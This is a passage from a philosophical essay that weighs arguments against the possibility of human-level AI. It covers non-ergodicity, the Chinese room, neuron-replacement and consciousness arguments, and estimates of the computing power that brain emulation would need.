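The map is chaotic but ergodic, so the average of x over one long run equals the average over many runs with different starting values. Both are 1/2. For a process X(t) with an average of E[X] over many parallel runs, the condition is

lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which, over time, every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle. Human lives are not like that. Someone who grows up in Osaka may speak Japanese nearly all her life, whereas an average over everyone alive mixes thousands of languages.

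Landgrebe and Smith also use a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The expected factor is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so average wealth over all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half of her rounds multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

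The two figures soon diverge. If players start with £100, their expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, because a few players win enormous amounts, but the median player has 52p. A player needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and only about 14% of players get that many.

A program can simulate this in a few lines. It starts with 100, multiplies by 1.5 or 0.6 at random, and repeats. It will show that most players lose and, with enough simulated players, that the average is high. So non-ergodicity can make an average over many people a bad guide to what will happen to one of them, but it doesn't make a process uncomputable or even hard to model.

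Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. They are right that it is unusually simple. Its two factors and their probabilities never change, whereas people in a conversation can change the subject, tone and purpose at any moment. But the changing rules make a conversation hard to model, and a process can be non-ergodic even when its rules are fixed.

A machine learning program adjusts itself until its average error on a set of examples is small. This guarantees small errors in future only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases will always include something outside that distribution. But this doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. In the gamble, a player's wealth is non-ergodic, yet every round draws its factor from the same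 distribution, and a program could learn the factors and their probabilities from a few thousand recorded rounds.

Distributions do shift in real life, and this causes learning programs to make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith often use conversation as an example, because each remark changes the context for the next, and they think nobody could collect a representative sample. Yet they also write that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully, so a program can evidently learn a good deal from an unrepresentative sample. People also learn from a limited past and then meet new situations, so the shift alone can't explain why only people would manage.

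The two examples also create a problem for the premise that nobody can model complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith have said that any one of the seven features makes a system complex. By that standard the map and the gamble are complex systems with perfect models, so the premise is false. Simon more charitably takes Landgrebe and Smith to mean systems with all seven features. The examples then don't refute the premise, but Landgrebe and Smith need to show that all seven together prevent modelling, since neither chaos nor non-ergodicity does so alone.

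### Their reply to Deutsch

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the inference from Deutsch's principle that a computer could simulate a brain. They object that the principle is a conjecture, that the simulation would need equations and starting conditions nobody can obtain, and that one simulated brain would follow only one of many possible trajectories.

Deutsch agreed that his principle is a conjecture. Landgrebe and Smith go further and claim that modern physics does not support it, because most physical models fit only artificial or highly idealised settings. They refer to a chapter on the status of physics in the second edition of their book (Landgrebe and Smith 2025), which otherwise keeps the same core argument. Physicists do test their theories mainly under controlled conditions, but a brain consists of ordinary atoms at ordinary temperatures, and the 2026 paper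 cites no experiment in which such matter departs from the known laws of physics.

The objection about equations and starting conditions is more serious. In quantum mechanics, the expression for a system's total energy, its Hamiltonian H, determines how the system changes. The operator

U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup>

turns an isolated system's state at one moment into its state a time t later. To apply this to a brain, someone would have to specify H and the starting state for about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, together with the surroundings that exchange energy and information with the brain. An instrument that measured a billion particles a second would need about three billion years. Even then it would not give the exact quantum state, because measuring a single quantum system generally disturbs it and reveals only part of its state.

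Physicists know more about the equations than this objection suggests. Robert Laughlin and David Pines pointed out in 2000 that physicists already have the Hamiltonian for everyday matter, which contains the energy of motion of electrons and atomic nuclei and the energy of their electrical attraction and repulsion. But the two added that nobody can solve the resulting equation accurately for more than about ten particles. So the basic law is known but useless for modeling a brain, and neuroscientists lack a higher-level model, perhaps one of neurons and their connections.

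Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek to show that a higher-level description can be enough. A balloonist doesn't need to apply the laws of mechanics to every atom of gas, and doing so would only distract her. She can learn most of what she needs from the gas's pressure and temperature. The most important factual disagreement here is probably over whether brains have a similar level, at which a model can leave out the finer detail and still get the behaviour right.

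Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that explaining in enough detail how mind and body are related would require understanding every cell, and every part of a cell, that contributes to consciousness. They also point out that partial faults, such as those caused by intoxication, are enough to impair the brain.

But brains keep working despite the noise in living tissue, so a person's abilities can't depend on the exact state of every particle. Intoxication can still impair those abilities because a drug, like a mistake in a model, pushes many cells in the same direction. A model would therefore have to get the typical behaviour of the molecules right, but not the position of each one, though this doesn't show that anyone will find such a model.

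The objection about a single trajectory does not seem to rule out a machine that matches the brain. Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, but a brain is not such a model either. They write that human brains can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. An exact simulation with the same connections to its surroundings would respond in the same way, so it would be intelligent by their definition, at least in its behaviour.

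### What they concede

In their reply to Deutsch, Landgrebe and Smith say they "do not claim" that the dynamics of a complex system are "uncomputable once known", and they accept that their view is compatible with a brain being simulable in principle. They can therefore accept that some program would reproduce what a brain does, but they claim that nobody can find it. Their objection is about what people can know and build, not about what the laws of physics allow.

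The same paper states that processes people cannot model mathematically "are not computable". Here "computable" has a different sense, since a program can exist even if nobody has a model from which to write it.

The concession also weakens the comparison with the halting problem. No program computes the halting function, so nobody could find one by luck. If a program that matches a brain exists, people might find it by trial and error or by a learning process, without first writing down a model. Landgrebe and Smith would then need to show that every such search must fail. In their 2026 paper, they describe the models as unobtainable "in practice", a much weaker claim than the mathematical impossibility in the book, but they still conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

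### Difficult or impossible

Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, made a related criticism before that paper appeared. He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. The conclusion that AGI is impossible depends on the second claim, and he argues that the book supports only the first. The proof about the halting function derives a contradiction from the assumption that a program computes it, but the book's argument derives none from the assumption that somebody has built a good model of a brain.

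Landgrebe and Smith expected critics to say that new mathematics may be invented. They answer that it would have to be a greater advance than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever be possible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and remarks that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also rejects the comparison with perpetual motion machines, which well-established laws of physics rule out, because no comparable law rules out a model of a brain.

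Landgrebe and Smith rely on a textbook about complex systems by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, who do not share their view. Rapaport quotes the three as saying that it is incorrect to claim such systems will never be understood, because complex systems are "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith have answered that the word refers here to processes in nature, not to computer programs. They may be right about the word, but Thurner, Klimek and Hanel still expect people to understand complex systems.

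Rapaport also doubts that an AGI would need a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, and people miss puns or respond badly in emergencies, so a machine only has to come within the range of human ability. He adds that a useful model has to leave things out, because an agent that tried to take in everything would never act.

Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument doesn't require a model to be perfect. They say nobody can model even a parrot well enough to reproduce how it masters a new situation while looking for food. Their definition of an adequate model supports this reply, because it allows errors that don't matter. But once they allow errors, how good the model has to be becomes a matter of degree. Mathematics alone can't show that every model of a brain will fall short, because whether a model is good enough depends on facts about brains and about the abilities one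 wants to reproduce.

Walid Saba (2022), an AI researcher, is more sympathetic. In a review with the same title as the book, he calls it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. But he objects that "never" is a very long time, and that mental processes might follow an undiscovered mathematics. He also argues that people can build things they can't model. For example, programs written in the language LISP can change their own behaviour as they run. Nobody has a general method for predicting what such programs will do, but they run on ordinary computers.

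Saba's example counts against the premise that emulating a system requires a model that predicts it. The programmer knows all the rules of the LISP program but has no shortcut for working out what they lead to. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that an engineer needs a machine that does what she intended, and that being unpredictable doesn't make a program intelligent. But people can test things they can't predict. For thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, brewers made good beer by repeating whatever had worked.

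Natural selection also produced brains without a model of them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineers could not set up a similar process in a machine because nobody can model evolution mathematically either. This reply assumes that people can start a process only if they can model where it will go, which Saba disputes.

### Copying one brain and making another

Simon grants that nobody can adequately model a system with all seven features, though he isn't sure this is true. He cites NASA's DART mission, which crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres across and 7 million miles away, changing its path. There is no general formula for how three or more bodies move under gravity, but NASA's approximations were good enough. He admits that asteroids are an easy case, and that even NASA can't forecast the weather a month ahead.

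His main objection is that copying a particular thing is different from making another thing of the same type. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a model might fail to predict what Simon would choose and still be as intelligent as a human. That failure would matter to someone who hopes to live on as a digital copy, but step 5 of the computability argument requires only human-level intelligence.

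The hurricane analogy is better evidence that machines could emulate human intelligence than that anyone will succeed in making them do so. Forecasters can simulate a typical hurricane because they have good equations for air and water, and nobody has equally good ones for thought. Simon accepts that no one has yet shown that human-level intelligence can be emulated as a type.

He adds a musical example for critics who think a machine must reproduce human behaviour exactly. The SP-1200, an electronic instrument of the 1980s, played beats on a rigid grid and could not reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing. Musicians such as the Wu-Tang Clan made music with it anyway. To show that a machine with a different style of thinking isn't intelligent, a critic would have to explain why the difference matters to intelligence.

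Simon also examines a short passage in which Landgrebe and Smith try to prove that no program can adequately model a complex system. They argue that a running program is a process in a logic system, so it can only model a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. A flat sheet of paper can be an accurate map of a mountain range. He also mentions the Game of Life, which has very simple rules but can behave in such complex ways that one has to run it to see what it will do.

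Landgrebe and Smith have answered that a program doesn't become a complex system by producing output like that of one. That may be true, but Simon's argument doesn't require the program to be a complex system. The aim is a system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human.

Simon's remaining criticism is that coping with complex surroundings doesn't set people apart from computers. If coping means handling the weather or the stock market as well as someone with accurate models could, people don't cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, computers can do that too. Landgrebe and Smith accepted that an argument from coping would have this flaw, but denied that their book contains such an argument. Simon's point is also limited. A computer can follow some rules of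 thumb, but that doesn't show that programmers can discover all the ones people use.

### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman gave a different argument from the openness of living things in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). It concerns what psychologists call affordances, which are the opportunities for action that an object or situation offers to someone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

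1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. The possible uses of an object do not form a definite list. A person can use a screwdriver to turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and there is no last item.
3. Nobody can deduce the next use from the earlier ones, because it depends on the user's goals and on whatever else is at hand.
4. An algorithm can only work with possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
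5. So no algorithm can find new uses in the way that organisms do.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman add that organisms have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive, whereas a program gets its goals from its designers. They conclude that no algorithm could do what organisms do, which is in one way a stronger claim than Landgrebe and Smith's that nobody can obtain the right model.

The claim about algorithms is the doubtful one. A program needs a fixed set of basic actions, but it doesn't need a list of everything it can achieve with them. For example, a program that prints every possible string of letters and spaces will eventually print every use of a screwdriver that anyone ever describes in plain English, along with a vast amount of nonsense. Human bodies also have a fixed set of basic actions, since someone who finds a new use for a screwdriver uses the same muscles in a new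 sequence. The difficulty is picking out the sequences worth trying.

Perhaps the best published answer predates the argument by twenty years. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, reported using a program that imitates natural selection to connect transistors into a circuit that would oscillate. The program tried out different connections on real hardware, kept those that scored best, and varied them. Some of the successful circuits picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computer equipment instead of generating their own oscillation. The metal tracks of the circuit board acted as an aerial, although nobody had given the program a list of uses for them.

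Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that Bird and Layzell chose the goal and built the switches. That is true, and the program had no reason of its own to make an oscillator. But a system can find an unforeseen way to reach a goal even if someone else chose the goal. The program found the aerial only because it tested its circuits in the real world, where there were radio waves that the designers would not have thought to include in a simulation. So an intelligent machine may need contact with the world to find new uses for things, but the program that controls it can still be an algorithm.

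The argument also does little to show that a computer couldn't simulate a brain. It may be impossible to list every use of a screwdriver, but the known laws of physics determine which states the particles in a brain can be in, and only finitely many of those states are distinguishable if Bekenstein's limit is correct. A woman who wedges a door with a screwdriver for the first time has found a new use for familiar matter. A sufficiently accurate simulation of her brain would produce the same signals that her brain sends to her hand, and it wouldn't need a list of the screwdriver's uses to do so.

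## Whether a simulated brain would think

Suppose a simulated brain works and sends the right signals to a pair of robotic hands. Searle accepted that a computer could carry out such a simulation but denied that running the program would give the computer a mind.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If told that a man ordered a hamburger, found it burned to a crisp and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Searle rejected the claim, which he called strong AI, that such a program literally understands the story. He did not object to weak AI, the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

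Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. An English rule book tells him which symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

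A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who favoured the systems reply, pointed out in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) that this man would be running an interpreter, as computers often do. An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program, and the two can have different abilities. For example, an interpreter may contain nothing about chess and still run a program that plays it well. So the man's ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether something else in his head understands it.

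Intuitions about the man may also be unreliable because nobody could do what he does. A small language model with seven billion adjustable numbers needs about 14 billion multiplications and additions for each word it produces. A person doing one per second without sleeping would take more than 400 years to produce one word.

The version of Searle's Chinese room closest to step 4 of the computability argument uses a program to simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. A man looks up which valves to turn, and the right answers come out. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He held that the pipes copy the pattern of firing but not the "causal properties" that let the brain produce understanding.

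Searle considered brains to be machines, and he allowed that something with a different chemistry might also have these properties and produce understanding. But he did not identify the properties, so nobody can check whether a particular computer has them.

### Storms and sums

Searle also remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

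But simulating some things does produce the real thing. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, the answer is 42, and anyone who needs the sum can use it. Unlike the water from a storm, a calculator's output is information, which is the same on paper or on a screen. The neuroscientist Anil Seth states a similar rule in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay that won a 2025 Berggruen Prize. He writes that simulating something creates it only if the thing is itself a computation.

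Searle replied that a computer can print "4" when someone types in "2 plus 2" but has no idea that "4" means 4. In his view, its users supply the meaning. He may be right, but the computer's answer is still correct.

Much of what people want from thinking is information, such as a proof, a diagnosis or a translation. A valid proof found by a simulated mathematician is as good as any other. The brain controls the body's muscles with nerve signals, and a robotic arm can respond to a computed version of those signals. The brain also releases hormones, and a simulation would need a separate device to do that.

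The pain of a toothache differs from the answer to a calculation, because it isn't a result that someone can copy out and use. A simulated brain might feel pain if pain depends only on how a brain's activity is organised, but it would not if pain depends on what the brain is made of. Comparing the brain to a storm or a calculator doesn't settle this, because choosing either comparison assumes an answer.

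### What step 5 requires

It helps to separate capability, which is what a system can do, from consciousness. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee and nothing it is like to be under deep anaesthesia. Seth draws the same distinction, describing intelligence as mainly about doing and consciousness as mostly about being.

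"Understanding" can refer to an ability or an experience. Someone who understands Chinese can answer questions in it and also experiences grasping what the words mean. In 1980 Searle wrote mostly about intentionality, a thought's property of being about something. He later tied the mind more closely to consciousness. A review in The New York Review of Books describes his view that all mental phenomena are actually or potentially conscious.

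Step 5 of the computability argument, that a machine could match human capability, doesn't depend on whether the machine has experiences. Searle's thought experiment assumes a match in one area, since the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He wrote that a system can have "human capacities in some realm" without intentionality, and gave his desk adding machine as an example. If he was right, a machine might do the work of a lawyer or a physicist without understanding any of it, and the work would be the same. His objection could therefore be correct without limiting what machines can do.

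Whether a machine is conscious still matters a great deal for other reasons. A conscious machine might suffer, and people would then have duties towards it.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's emulation argument was about behaviour, but in the 1990s he also argued that the right organisation is enough for experience. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips until the whole brain was silicon. Each chip would respond to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so the rest of the brain would carry on as before and the person's behaviour wouldn't change.

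If the silicon brain has no experience, then the person's experience must have disappeared during the replacement. It might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have ended a full inner life. If it faded instead, then halfway through, the person would look at a ripe tomato, have only a faint pinkish experience, and sincerely report a bright red. Chalmers found it hard to believe that someone could reason normally and be so wrong about her own experience. He concluded that the experience would stay the same throughout.

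People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But brain damage helps explain their mistake, whereas every part of the half-silicon brain does the same job as before.

Seth objects that a perfect silicon replacement for a neuron is impossible. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of metabolism. He thinks a chip would need its own metabolism to replace such a neuron. This seems too strong, because if the neuron follows computable laws, a program could track how much waste the neuron would have produced and make the chip fire at the right moments.

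*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general objection by the philosopher Rosa Cao. A neuron responds to many chemicals and constantly changes its own connections, and Cao argues that the laws of nature tie these functions to the neuron's materials. If she is right, Chalmers's scenario can't happen and so doesn't support his conclusion. But that would not show that silicon can't be conscious.

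Even if the argument works, it applies most directly to a brain made of separate, physically connected chips. An ordinary computer works through its simulated neurons with far fewer processors. Extending the conclusion to that computer requires assuming that this difference in physical structure doesn't matter.

### Seth's case for living matter

Seth thinks that consciousness is more likely to depend on life than on computation. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and uses the errors to correct its predictions. In this theory, the brain also uses predictions to control the body, for example to keep heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods feel good or bad because they reflect how well this control is going. He sees a continuous link between metabolism and experience because every cell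 also has to keep itself alive, by constantly rebuilding itself.

He adds that brains have no clear division between software and hardware. An algorithm stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, but a living cell decays if it stops working.

Seth says he has no "knock-down argument" and that his is a minority view. He points out that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But those animals all have neurons too, so we can't tell from them whether life or a certain kind of network matters. His account of emotion explains why a creature with a body to protect would have states that track success and failure. It is less clear why such states should involve experience in a living body but not in a machine that regulates itself the same way.

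He also sees a contradiction in the hope of surviving as a very detailed brain simulation. He argues that if the simulation needs all that biological detail, then something besides computation probably matters. But the detail might be needed just to get the computation right.

None of this counts against step 5. Seth accepts that AI systems "can certainly do things" and expects them to get smarter. He also doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, and worries more about brain-like tissue grown from stem cells than about new language models.

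### Which objections concern what a machine can do

Campero and colleagues sorted 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers, without taking sides. They separated objections about the inputs and outputs a computer can produce from those about its algorithm and those about its physical make-up. They also graded each objection by its force:

- Degree 1: it challenges the idea that computation determines consciousness, without ruling out a conscious digital computer.
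- Degree 2: it presents serious practical difficulties.
- Degree 3: it implies that a conscious digital computer is impossible.

| Level | Objections, with their degree of force |
|---|---|
| Input and output | Gödel's theorem (3); chaotic coupling of brain, body and surroundings (3); too much computation to be practical (2) |
| Algorithm | Computer architecture (1); physical time (1); analogue processing (3); what counts as a representation (2) |
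| Physical make-up | Computation depends on what could have happened (1); causal structure (3); splitting one computer into two (3); electromagnetic fields (3); biological complexity (2); self-producing life (1); quantum properties (1) |

Only the three input-output objections directly concern what a machine can do, and they are versions of arguments by Lucas, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith. Even if the other 11 were all correct, a computer could still answer every question as a person would. Some cases are borderline because the same idea can support objections at different levels. For example, analogue processing would affect capability if brains used it to compute something that digital computers can't.

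The objection from causal structure comes from integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi) that depends on how a system's parts physically affect one another. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three networks, each with three on-off units. All three networks count inputs and respond after the eighth, so they behave identically. But because their units are connected differently, Φ is high for the first network, lower for the second and zero for the third.

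The theory also assigns zero consciousness to any network without loops, and such networks can reproduce any input-output function. So according to the theory, an unconscious system could do whatever a conscious one does. Many researchers reject the theory, but its supporters can't consistently use it to argue that machines will lack human abilities.

### From consciousness back to capability

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) draw a conclusion about abilities, but they mostly argue that computation is not enough for consciousness. One of their examples is an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true". They infer that computation depends on an observer's interpretation, whereas consciousness does not. They think consciousness belongs to systems that maintain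 themselves through metabolism.

Even if this is right, relabelling the voltages doesn't change what the gate does. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level whatever anyone calls the voltages in its circuits.

The paper's last paragraph moves from consciousness to AGI. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Computation alone does not produce consciousness.
2. Consciousness may affect what people do.
3. If it does, no system that only computes can do everything a conscious person does.
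4. So computation alone can't produce AGI.

The conclusion drops the "if", but a larger gap comes before the third statement. Something can cause an effect in people without being the only possible cause of it. For example, kidneys use living cells to filter blood, but a dialysis machine can filter it without them. Bishop and Nasuto need the extra premise that some human abilities *require* consciousness, so that no unconscious process could produce the same performance.

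This premise conflicts with steps 1 to 3 of the computability argument. If those steps are true of brains, a computer could simulate a whole brain and produce the same outputs, including any that consciousness helps to cause. If the simulation is unconscious, producing those outputs doesn't require consciousness. If it is conscious, computation is enough for consciousness. So anyone who accepts that computation is not enough has to give up either the extra premise or one of the first three steps.

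Some of the theories that Bishop and Nasuto mention contradict one of those steps. The neurophysiologist John Eccles noted that nerve endings release their chemical signals with a certain probability, and he proposed that a non-physical mind selects among the possible outcomes, which contradicts step 1. Penrose's uncomputable physics contradicts step 3. Bishop and Nasuto leave open whether any such theory is correct. Without one, the claim that consciousness has effects doesn't show that a computer can't reproduce those effects.

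They also appeal to a mathematical argument by the biologist Robert Rosen, which his student Aloisius Louie later completed. An organism makes and repairs its own working parts, whereas a factory makes a computer's chips. Rosen and Louie argued that no mechanism can have this kind of closed organisation, however many parts it has. But their argument is about how a system maintains itself, not which tasks it can do. A program that simulates a cell doesn't have to make its own chips to calculate what the cell will do next. In 2010 Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues simulated a small chemical network of Rosen's type, which makes all its own catalysts. The simulated network maintained itself while the catalysts decayed.

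One of Bishop and Nasuto's own thought experiments counts against the extra premise. They describe a "zombie mouse" that finds food and avoids predators exactly as a real mouse does but has no inner life. If such a mouse is possible, a mouse's abilities don't require consciousness, and Bishop and Nasuto would have to explain why human abilities do.

Direct evidence for the premise would be a task that conscious people can do and unconscious systems persistently can't. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight, but they rarely use this information without prompting. This suggests that awareness and the flexible use of information go together in human brains, but it doesn't show that they must in a machine with a different design. Bishop and Nasuto refer to "dimensions of human capability" that computation can't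 reach, but they don't name a task that would test this. They also accept that in many practical settings, language models already produce work indistinguishable from a competent person's.

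## How much of the brain a copy must include, and what it would cost

Step 4 of the computability argument could be true even if running a copy of a brain always took more computing power than anyone had. The computing power needed depends mostly on how much detail the copy has to include.

### From brain regions down to particles

A copy could keep track of anything from the activity of whole brain regions to the position of every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguished eleven levels of detail and estimated what most of them would require for a human brain running at normal speed. These are seven of them:

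| Level | What the program keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
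| 7 | Also the concentrations of proteins | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 9 | Also the states and locations of proteins within the cell | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10 | The position and velocity of every molecule | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

Levels 1 and 2 treat the brain as a set of large functional units, and Sandberg and Bostrom gave no computing speed for them. The neuron model described earlier, with one equation and one rule, belongs to level 4. Level 5 divides the brain's neurons into about 10<sup>15</sup> compartments. If a program updates each compartment 10,000 times a second, and each update takes 1,000 operations, it performs 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second.

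Level 11 is the quantum level, where an exact description of n two-state parts, such as the qubits of a quantum computer, takes 2<sup>n</sup> numbers. This exponential growth makes the method intractable. Fifty parts already need about 10<sup>15</sup> numbers, which would fill some 18,000 terabytes. At the other levels, doubling the amount of tissue roughly doubles the work, so computer scientists would call them tractable. But a tractable computation can still be far too large to carry out. Level 10, for example, takes 10<sup>43</sup> operations.

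A copy of the brain could leave out individual molecules if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that fine detail affects the larger scale only in ways a simple rule can summarise. The gas in Wilczek's balloon has this property, but turbulent water does not, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level between atoms and whole regions, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible if it did not.

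In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts thought the cut-off might be at levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence, since the people polled were already interested in emulation. The range most of them chose also leaves the amount of computation needed very uncertain, because level 6 takes ten million times as many operations as level 4.

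Simulating the brain in less detail takes less computing power but requires knowing more about how the brain works, because physicists understand how molecules move far better than anyone understands what a brain region computes.

### Carlsmith's estimate

A functional match might need less computing than an emulation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts on how many operations per second would be enough. He considered four methods:

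- The mechanistic method estimates what it would take to model the brain's signals and learning in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales the program's cost up to the whole brain.
- The limit method works out the most computing that the brain's energy supply could pay for.
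- The communication method uses the rate at which information travels between parts of the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

The mechanistic method gave him a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. One way to get this range is to assume that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to handle each one. The range is below Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 4, partly because their program updates its model a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrives.

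The limit method relies on the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most that many operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, since the operations a computer needs might not correspond to bits that the brain erases.

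He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He gave little weight to the functional method because it is unclear how much of the retina's or visual cortex's work the programs do. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he reached may lean towards low estimates.

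In 2020 Nvidia's V100 chip performed about 10<sup>14</sup> low-precision operations per second and cost about $10,000. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025, performs about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> of the same kind of operations per second. One of these chips exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate, and 40 reach the top of his mechanistic range. Reaching 10<sup>21</sup> would take 400,000 chips, which at up to 1.4 kilowatts each would draw up to 560 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized power station.

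A brain simulation needs enough memory as well as speed. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating one mouse neuron with a fairly simple model takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, 10 to 140 Blackwell Ultra chips would be fast enough to simulate a human brain's 86 billion neurons. But storing the model would take 4,500 to 9,000 chips, because each holds only 288 gigabytes. The chips would also have to exchange data fast enough to keep up with one another. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store a simulated brain's connections, so his program had to regenerate its anatomy at every step.

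### Enough hardware is not a program

Carlsmith's estimates all assume the right software, and he doesn't estimate how hard it would be to create.

If programmers produce the software by training, the training takes far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture. Training it took about 10<sup>19</sup>, a billion times as many. So a machine that can run a brain-sized program at full speed may have far too little computing power to train one.

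Emulation would get the software by copying the brain. This would require a list of the brain's parts and connections, and a rule for how each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that it would not require understanding how the whole brain produces thought.

Compiling the list is slow. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's errors. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images of one human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes. The largest piece of human brain imaged this way is about one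 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The pictures also leave out much of the information the rules require. They show where two neurons make contact, but little about the molecules that determine how strongly one affects the other, so modellers must measure these strengths separately or guess them.

### A worm that nobody has fully simulated

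The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Forty years later, nobody has produced a simulation that does everything the worm does, including crawling, searching for food, learning which smells go with a meal, and sleeping.

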